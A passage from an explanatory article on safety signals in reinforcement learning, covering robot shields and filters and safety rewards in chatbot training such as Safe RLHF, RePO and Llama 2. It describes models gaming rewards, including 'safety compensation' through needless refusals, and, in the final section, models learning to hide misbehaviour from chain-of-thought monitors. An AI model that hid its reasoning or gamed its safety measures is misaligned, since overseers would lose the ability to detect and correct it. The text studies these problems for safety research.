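
The warehouse robot loses a point at every step, so a run that seemed to end at its first move with −1 would look better than the 8-step route, and the robot would learn to get itself blocked. To prevent this, a designer would first have to rewrite the reward so that it was never negative.

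SAILR's guarantees cover the policy after the shield is gone. If the algorithm comes within ε of the best score on the altered problem, the final policy's risk is at most ε above that of the backup policy. Its return is at most

2P ÷ (1 − γ) + ε

below that of the best safe policy, where γ is the discount factor and P is the probability that the shield would have overridden that policy. With γ = 0.99, returns are between 0 and 100. If the shield would have interrupted the best policy on 1% of runs, the first term is 2 points. If it would have done so on half of them, the term is 100 and the guarantee says nothing about performance.

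The guarantee depends on the algorithm learning the altered problem well. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) show in *Safety Filtering While Training* how much can go wrong when a filter is removed. They trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight that went slightly beyond its permitted area, so following the path perfectly was unsafe. Their filter simulated the next 20 steps and made the smallest correction that kept the quadrotor able to stay safe. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight times the squared size of the correction.

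The table compares policies trained with and without the filter. The filtered runs also started only from states where the filter could find a safe path. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training method | Training steps outside the limits | Return with filter on | Return with filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
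| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |

With a low correction weight, the agent came to depend on the filter and could hardly fly without it. A weight of 10 preserved its performance when the filter was removed. Every policy still broke the safety limits without the filter, although higher weights made violations less frequent. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the filter on.

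The large drop in training violations is clear evidence for filtering. The evidence that filtering improves final performance is weaker, because the gain over the best penalty was about 4 points and returns varied by about 14. The filter also made each training step about five times slower, although the filtered agents needed fewer steps.

The researchers then tested policies trained in simulation on a real quadrotor, with the filter on in every flight. A policy trained with the filter and a weight of 1 scored 316 out of 375. One trained with a penalty of 1 per violation and no filter scored 312, so a well-chosen penalty did almost as well. A policy trained with neither scored 264, partly because the policy and the filter counteracted each other.

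### Filters in the environment and filters in the policy

A designer can treat a shield as part of the environment or as part of the policy. If the shield is part of the environment, the agent records the action it proposed and what happened next, as in the first two cases for the warehouse robot. This works with any learning algorithm. Algorithms that learn only from their own current behaviour, such as PPO, need this kind of record because the shield's substitute action didn't come from their policy.

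The drawback is that different proposals can have identical results. Suppose a shield limits the robot's turns towards the stairs to 10 degrees. Proposals of 20 and 40 degrees both produce a 10-degree turn and the same reward, so the reward doesn't teach the agent to propose smaller turns. A penalty equal to the squared correction would be 100 for the first proposal and 900 for the second, which gives the agent an incentive to reduce the angle.

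If the shield is part of the policy, the agent records the action it actually carried out. It also has to know which actions are forbidden when it estimates future rewards, or it may count on rewards that the shield makes unreachable. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works this way. It replaces each unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action, records the replacement, and counts only safe actions when estimating a state's value. The policy can still propose any action, so the filter has to check each one.

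Cai and colleagues tested the effect of the change to the estimates by removing it and keeping the filter on the agent's actions. Scores fell on all six Atari games they tested. In Qbert, the score fell from 17,464 to 13,478, slightly below the 13,867 that the agent scored with no filter. This suggests that blocking actions without adjusting what the agent learns can be worse than not blocking them.

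But the evidence is mixed. In another of their comparisons, an agent whose filter only blocked actions outscored an unfiltered agent on all five games. The full method's scores also differ between the two comparisons (17,464 and 14,627 in Qbert), so neither set is precise enough to settle the question. In a separate safety test on the game Seaquest, the full method ran for a median of 9,634 steps before its first violation, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative.

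The same choice arises in systems where a person can take control of a robot. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF turns the start of each takeover into a negative reward. Another method, HIL-SERL, stores the person's corrections for the agent to learn from. RLIF is useful when the person can recognise danger but isn't good at the task, because the agent doesn't have to treat the corrections as good examples.

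### Whether a shield fits a reward-only design

Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who proposed ROSARL, argue that shields are compatible with a reward-only framework because they change the environment, not the reward. This is largely true of a shield that sends the agent no signal. Hunt and colleagues describe theirs as a wrapper around the environment, and Saunders and colleagues say that blocking in effect changes how a game moves from one state to the next. The agent still faces an ordinary problem with a single reward, so an ordinary algorithm can solve it.

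A shield can change the reward that follows a proposed action. If a robot proposes to accelerate and the shield makes it brake, the robot receives the reward for braking. If the shield's decisions depend on past events, the state must also include those events. Otherwise, the agent will see the same proposal allowed at one time and overridden at another for no visible reason.

The claim fits the other designs less well. Saunders et al., Wagener et al. and Pizarro Bejarano et al. all change the reward after blocking an action. *Guardian* gives the learning algorithm a list of permitted actions, which is a separate safety signal.

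More importantly, the claim doesn't show that a reward is sufficient for safety. The warehouse robot's original reward has no term for crashes, yet with a shield the robot never crashes. Someone had to put all the knowledge about the stairs into the shield. A shield can therefore work with a reward-only learning algorithm while the system still depends on safety information from outside the reward.

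### Shields learned from accidents

When no model or rule is available, the shield has to learn what is dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning In Black-Box Environments Via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADVICE, a method that starts with no prior knowledge. The agent first acts without protection for a number of runs. ADVICE then trains a neural network to place safe examples close together and unsafe ones far from them. It classifies each new action as safe or unsafe based on the nearest examples, and becomes more or less cautious depending on how safely the agent has recently behaved.

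ADVICE reduced violations during training by about 50% compared with other methods. It needed between 500 and 1,000 unprotected runs before its shield became useful, while an earlier method needed about 10,000. This improvement helps in a simulator, or where accidents do little harm, but not where a robot's first fall down a lift shaft would destroy it.

The labels also limit what the shield can learn. ADVICE labels an action unsafe only if it leads directly to a failure that ends the run. It labels an action safe if the action is the first of a run or completes some or all of the task, and it leaves all other actions unlabelled. On the warehouse robot's short route, the first step would therefore be labelled safe. The second would be labelled safe in nine runs out of ten and unsafe in the other, so when the robot is about to walk past the stairs, most of the nearest examples would be labelled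 safe.

### Harm that builds up over many steps

A shield that checks one action at a time can miss a danger that builds up over several actions. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. They point out that this isn't true of losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, a robot whose battery is running down can move away from its charger in individually harmless steps until it can no longer get back.

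Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues address part of this problem with a filter that looks ahead. It accepts an action only if it can find a path from the resulting state to a set of states in which a known controller can keep the quadrotor safe indefinitely. A similar filter for the robot would refuse any move that left too little charge for the trip back.

Looking ahead doesn't help when small harms are individually acceptable but add up to too much. If a shield allows any move that causes at most one scrape on a shelf, the robot can make 100 such moves and cause 100 scrapes. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use a running total to prevent this. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data. This policy takes over whenever

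cost so far + predicted further cost ≥ limit.

The prediction assumes that the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the cautious policy for the rest of the run. It includes a safety margin where the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. Suppose the limit is 10 scrapes, the robot has already caused 7, and later scrapes count as much as earlier ones. The robot may take a shortcut if the prediction is 2 more scrapes, but the cautious policy takes over if the prediction is 4.

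SOOPER trains the agent in a learned simulation, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there, instead of SAILR's fixed −1. It therefore avoids giving up control only when it can collect more reward by continuing safely. For the warehouse robot, this produces nearly the same tie as a shield that sends the agent no signal, so the cautious policy has to stay in place after training.

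Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of its cautious starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. SOOPER also stayed within the limits on five simulated tasks.

Wendl and colleagues prove that their method is safe with high probability, provided that the starting policy is already safe and the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. The guarantee limits the expected total cost of a run. They leave two things to future work: limits on the probability of entering particular states, and agents that learn without being reset between runs.

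Like any other safety signal, a running total leaves out harms that nobody measures. A shield that checks only for scrapes, stairs and battery charge will let the robot stack crates one at a time in front of a fire exit until they block it.

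## Safety signals in the training of language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots. The language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The reward usually arrives when the answer is complete. No physical sensor can detect a harmful answer, so the reward has to come from people's judgements or from another model that imitates those judgements.

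### One comparison, two questions

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the predicted probability that a person picks A is 88%. The training program then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. It also subtracts a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the original model, partly because drifting may lead the language model to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

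*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a comparison in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organised. The second answer is more helpful but also more harmful. An annotator who has to pick one must decide how much harm the extra help is worth, but the data include only the choice.

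Annotators found it easier to judge helpfulness and safety separately. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference, crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. Researchers who checked a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

### Rules added to one reward

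A developer can keep a single reward and control more precisely what goes into it. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness. They then wrote a policy on which requests the chatbot should answer, which it should refuse briefly, and which it should decline with sympathy, such as requests for methods of self-harm.

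They broke the policy into statements that are either true or false, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticises the user". Another language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is then

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

Each φ is a number from the grader, usually one of these probabilities, and each w is its weight. A program fits the weights to sets of four sample answers per prompt so that, as far as possible, each better answer scores at least 1 point more than each worse one.

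Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 points to instructions for a crime and 1 point to a polite refusal. For the refusal to win by the 1-point margin, the rules have to shift the difference between the scores by 3 points. If the grader assigns "complies" a probability of 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, a weight of −3 on "complies" is enough. The calculation resembles the one for the warehouse robot's crash penalty, but the weight can stay small because the grader scores every answer, whereas the robot lost points only when it crashed.

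The method needed 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, so developers can change the policy without collecting thousands of new comparisons. But the method requires a capable grader. The largest one judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8%.

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large chatbot. People judged the answers for the first two columns of results. The last column gives automatic judgements of answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

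| Training | No disallowed content | No needless refusal | No disallowed content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The researchers prefer the rule-based version because it has the highest F1 score, an average that weights the first two columns equally. A developer who considered a harmful answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably choose the version trained on human comparisons, because it produced disallowed content on about 0.2% of the WildChat prompts, compared with 4% for the rule-based version. Someone still has to decide how to weigh harmful answers against needless refusals, either when setting the reward or when choosing the test score.

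The human comparisons also needed correcting. The first model trained on them achieved a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the test set. The annotators had supplied too few examples of low-ranked refusals, so the model did not learn that refusing a harmless question was a mistake.

Rule-based rewards are still a reward-only design from the language model's point of view, but the developers can inspect and change each rule separately.

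### Two reward models and a switch

For its chatbot Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the training program used only one of the two scores for each answer:

- the safety score, if developers had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score in all other cases.

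The program then rescaled the chosen score and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.95. The program uses 0.10 if the answer's safety score is 0.10, but 0.95 if its safety score is 0.16. With a weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score could make up for a low safety score, but here it can't. The developers had to choose a threshold instead of a weight.

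In Meta's safety tests, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. Unless their prompts had a tag, the rest would receive the helpfulness score and could be rewarded for being helpful in a harmful way.

The Llama 2 rule puts safety first when scoring each answer, but not across the whole policy. The learning algorithm still maximises an average, so it can accept a few answers with very low safety scores if the same change to the model improves many others. The rule is therefore consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a single reward cannot generally express a strict preference for safer policies.

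Meta trained separate models for safety and helpfulness because it thought the tension between the two goals might confuse a single model. On pairs of answers from Meta's safety data, the safety model did slightly better than the helpfulness model, predicting people's preferences 64.5% of the time compared with 62.8%. On the helpfulness data, the helpfulness model did better, at 63.2% compared with 56.2%. Both models had trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data, and the comparison did not include a single model trained to do both jobs.

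### A reward and a cost for language models

Dai and colleagues kept the two signals separate for longer. Their annotators ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

The labels are necessary because comparisons alone don't give a score a meaningful zero. Adding 100 points to every answer's score would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. A comparison can therefore show that one answer is less harmful than another, but not that either is acceptable. The cost model learns from both the comparisons and the labels, which place zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe. Its output has the interpretation

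probability of being judged more harmful than a borderline answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−cost)).

A cost of −1 corresponds to a probability of 27%, and a cost of +5 to 99.3%.

The training program maximises average helpfulness subject to a limit on average cost, which it weights by a multiplier that rises when the cost exceeds the limit. The researchers applied this method to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot based on Meta's first Llama model, over three rounds. From the second round, they also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training data. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges and GPT-4 rated the final model more helpful than the original.

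They also made the comparison that the Safety Gym study had left out, by training models on the reward minus a fixed weight times the cost, with seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less put too little emphasis on safety, and weights of 5 or more put too little on helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. The researchers tried no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The results are useful evidence that adjusting the weight during training can help, though they come from one small model with GPT-4 as the judge.

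Harmlessness improved much less when the cost came from an ordinary safety classifier instead of the cost model. The benefit of a separate cost therefore depended partly on having rankings as well as safe and unsafe labels.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. It divides the merged signal by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier:

(reward − λ × cost) ÷ (1 + λ).

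The two weights always add up to 1, so a large multiplier shifts attention to safety without making the whole signal very large. The multiplier changes according to

new λ = old λ × e^(α × old λ × excess cost),

where α is the step size. This keeps λ above zero, but also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With α = 0.1 and an excess cost of 1, a multiplier of 1 rises by about 10.5% in one update, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 1%. A model that has been safe for a long time could therefore become harmful again before the penalty catches up.

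### What an average hides

The costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, unlike the warehouse robot's count of crashes. Very safe answers can therefore offset harmful ones. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and 10 harmful answers have a cost of +5, the average is

(90 × (−1) + 10 × 5) ÷ 100 = −0.4.

This meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of the answers are harmful. With these costs, the limit would allow up to one answer in six to be harmful. If the safe answers became safer and their cost fell to −2, it would allow up to two in seven.

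A model can lower its average cost by being overcautious with harmless questions, which lets it give harmful answers elsewhere and still meet the limit. Tightening the limit to −0.5 would rule out the example above, but the model could comply by lowering the average cost of its 90 safe answers to about −1.11, without changing the 10 harmful ones.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They limited the average cost instead because ordinary reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee a limit on every possible answer. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting weakness "safety compensation". In one test, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training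 with the average limit did not make it safer.

Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation or RePO, counts only the positive part of each cost:

positive part = the larger of cost and 0.

In the example, the 90 safe answers now count as 0 and the 10 harmful ones still count as 5, so the average is 0.5, which exceeds the limit. The average of the positive parts can be zero only if no answer has a positive cost.

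RePO sorts each batch of answers into safe and unsafe ones. It optimizes only helpfulness for safe answers, and uses the same weighted combination of reward and cost as Safe RLHF-V for unsafe ones. The multiplier λ rises with the average positive part of the cost until it reaches a cap, and it never falls.

The researchers trained two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, and compared RePO with two methods that limit the average cost, Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO adjusts the language model directly from comparisons, without reinforcement learning. The first three columns of results use the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and the last uses safety judgments from GPT-4.

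| Model and training | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, original | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama, original | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
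| Llama, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give many unsafe answers. The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −6.92, far below the limit of zero, but the cost model rated 23% of its answers unsafe. RePO had the highest share of safe answers on both models and by both measures. The Llama comparison is the better test of the training methods because the researchers applied all three to the same starting model, whereas the competing Alpaca models were versions that other teams had already released.

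RePO doesn't completely remove the trade-off. While the average is above zero, one answer with a cost of 5 counts as much as five answers with a cost of 1. Because the multiplier λ is capped, a helpful enough answer can still be worthwhile despite its penalty. The limit of zero also means that λ can rise but never fall, as with the ban on floor contact for Ishihara and colleagues' robot. It then acts as a penalty that only grows, which brings RePO closer to a reward-only design.

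The method also depends heavily on where the cost model places zero. If the model mistakenly gives an unsafe answer a cost of −0.1, the answer receives no penalty. Such mistakes are probably not rare, since a combined cost model that Dai and colleagues built to evaluate their three rounds classified about 86% of answers correctly.

Later methods change other parts of the design. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three more successors: HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average, and SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem through supervised learning.

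The 2026 paper's own method, LARA, applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the language model generates its answer. The separate cost therefore works more like a shield, because it changes the system's output without changing the model itself.

### When a measure becomes a reward

The table above also has a measurement problem, because RePO trained its models with the same cost model that later rated them 96.1% and 91.5% safe. GPT-4 rated them 72.0% and 68.6% safe, but the gap doesn't show how much training distorted the cost model's ratings. GPT-4 rated responses to mostly different prompts, and it had also given the original models much lower safety rates than the cost model had.

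A measure can become misleading even if it was accurate before training. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful and a checker catches 90 of them. If training removes exactly those 90, the checker will find no harmful answers, although 10 remain. The model is much safer than before, but the checker can no longer measure how safe it is.

The usual precaution is to test the model with something that was not used in its training. Meta kept a more general reward model, trained on public data, to check whether its main reward models were drifting away from people's preferences, and did not observe this. Llama 2 beat ChatGPT by a wider margin when Meta's own reward models scored the comparison than when GPT-4 did, but it still won over 60% of the time with GPT-4.

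Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic safety test overlaps with their training signal, because both use the same grader's statements. They therefore also used human judges and two other automatic tools. On the WildChat prompts, all three automatic tools rated between 95% and 96% of the rule-based model's answers safe, so the overlap probably didn't inflate that result much.

### Keeping a safety signal out of training

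Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can have another model check this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but must then decide whether the findings should also affect the reward.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warned that penalising a model for what a monitor flags can teach the model to hide it. OpenAI recommended against strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even though such pressure may improve performance in the short run. Because unrestricted reasoning may be unsuitable for users to read, OpenAI suggested using a separate model to summarise or clean it up.

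On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one of the proposal's guidelines is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The grader can then score what the model does, while the reasoning remains available as a separate check.

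This separation can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders saw the reasoning in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this made the models harder to monitor.

The main objection to withholding a safety signal is that a withheld signal corrects nothing by itself. If a bump sensor only writes to a log, the warehouse robot will keep falling down the stairs until an engineer reads the log and acts on it. A penalty at least pushes the learning algorithm towards changing the robot's behaviour.

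The two uses can be combined, as long as they rely on different information. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also wants graders to penalise attempts to exploit test environments, and wants live monitors that can pause a run and alert a person. The penalty would discourage misbehaviour that the graders can detect in a model's actions, and the monitors could catch some of what the graders miss.

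Developers can weaken the monitor's independence even if they keep its warnings out of the reward. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest warnings, that version may be safer, or the monitor may just miss more of its misbehaviour. The developer needs a different test to tell which.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it measures how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment. A test of a monitor needs examples where people already know what the model did, so it can't show how often the monitor misses misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for.
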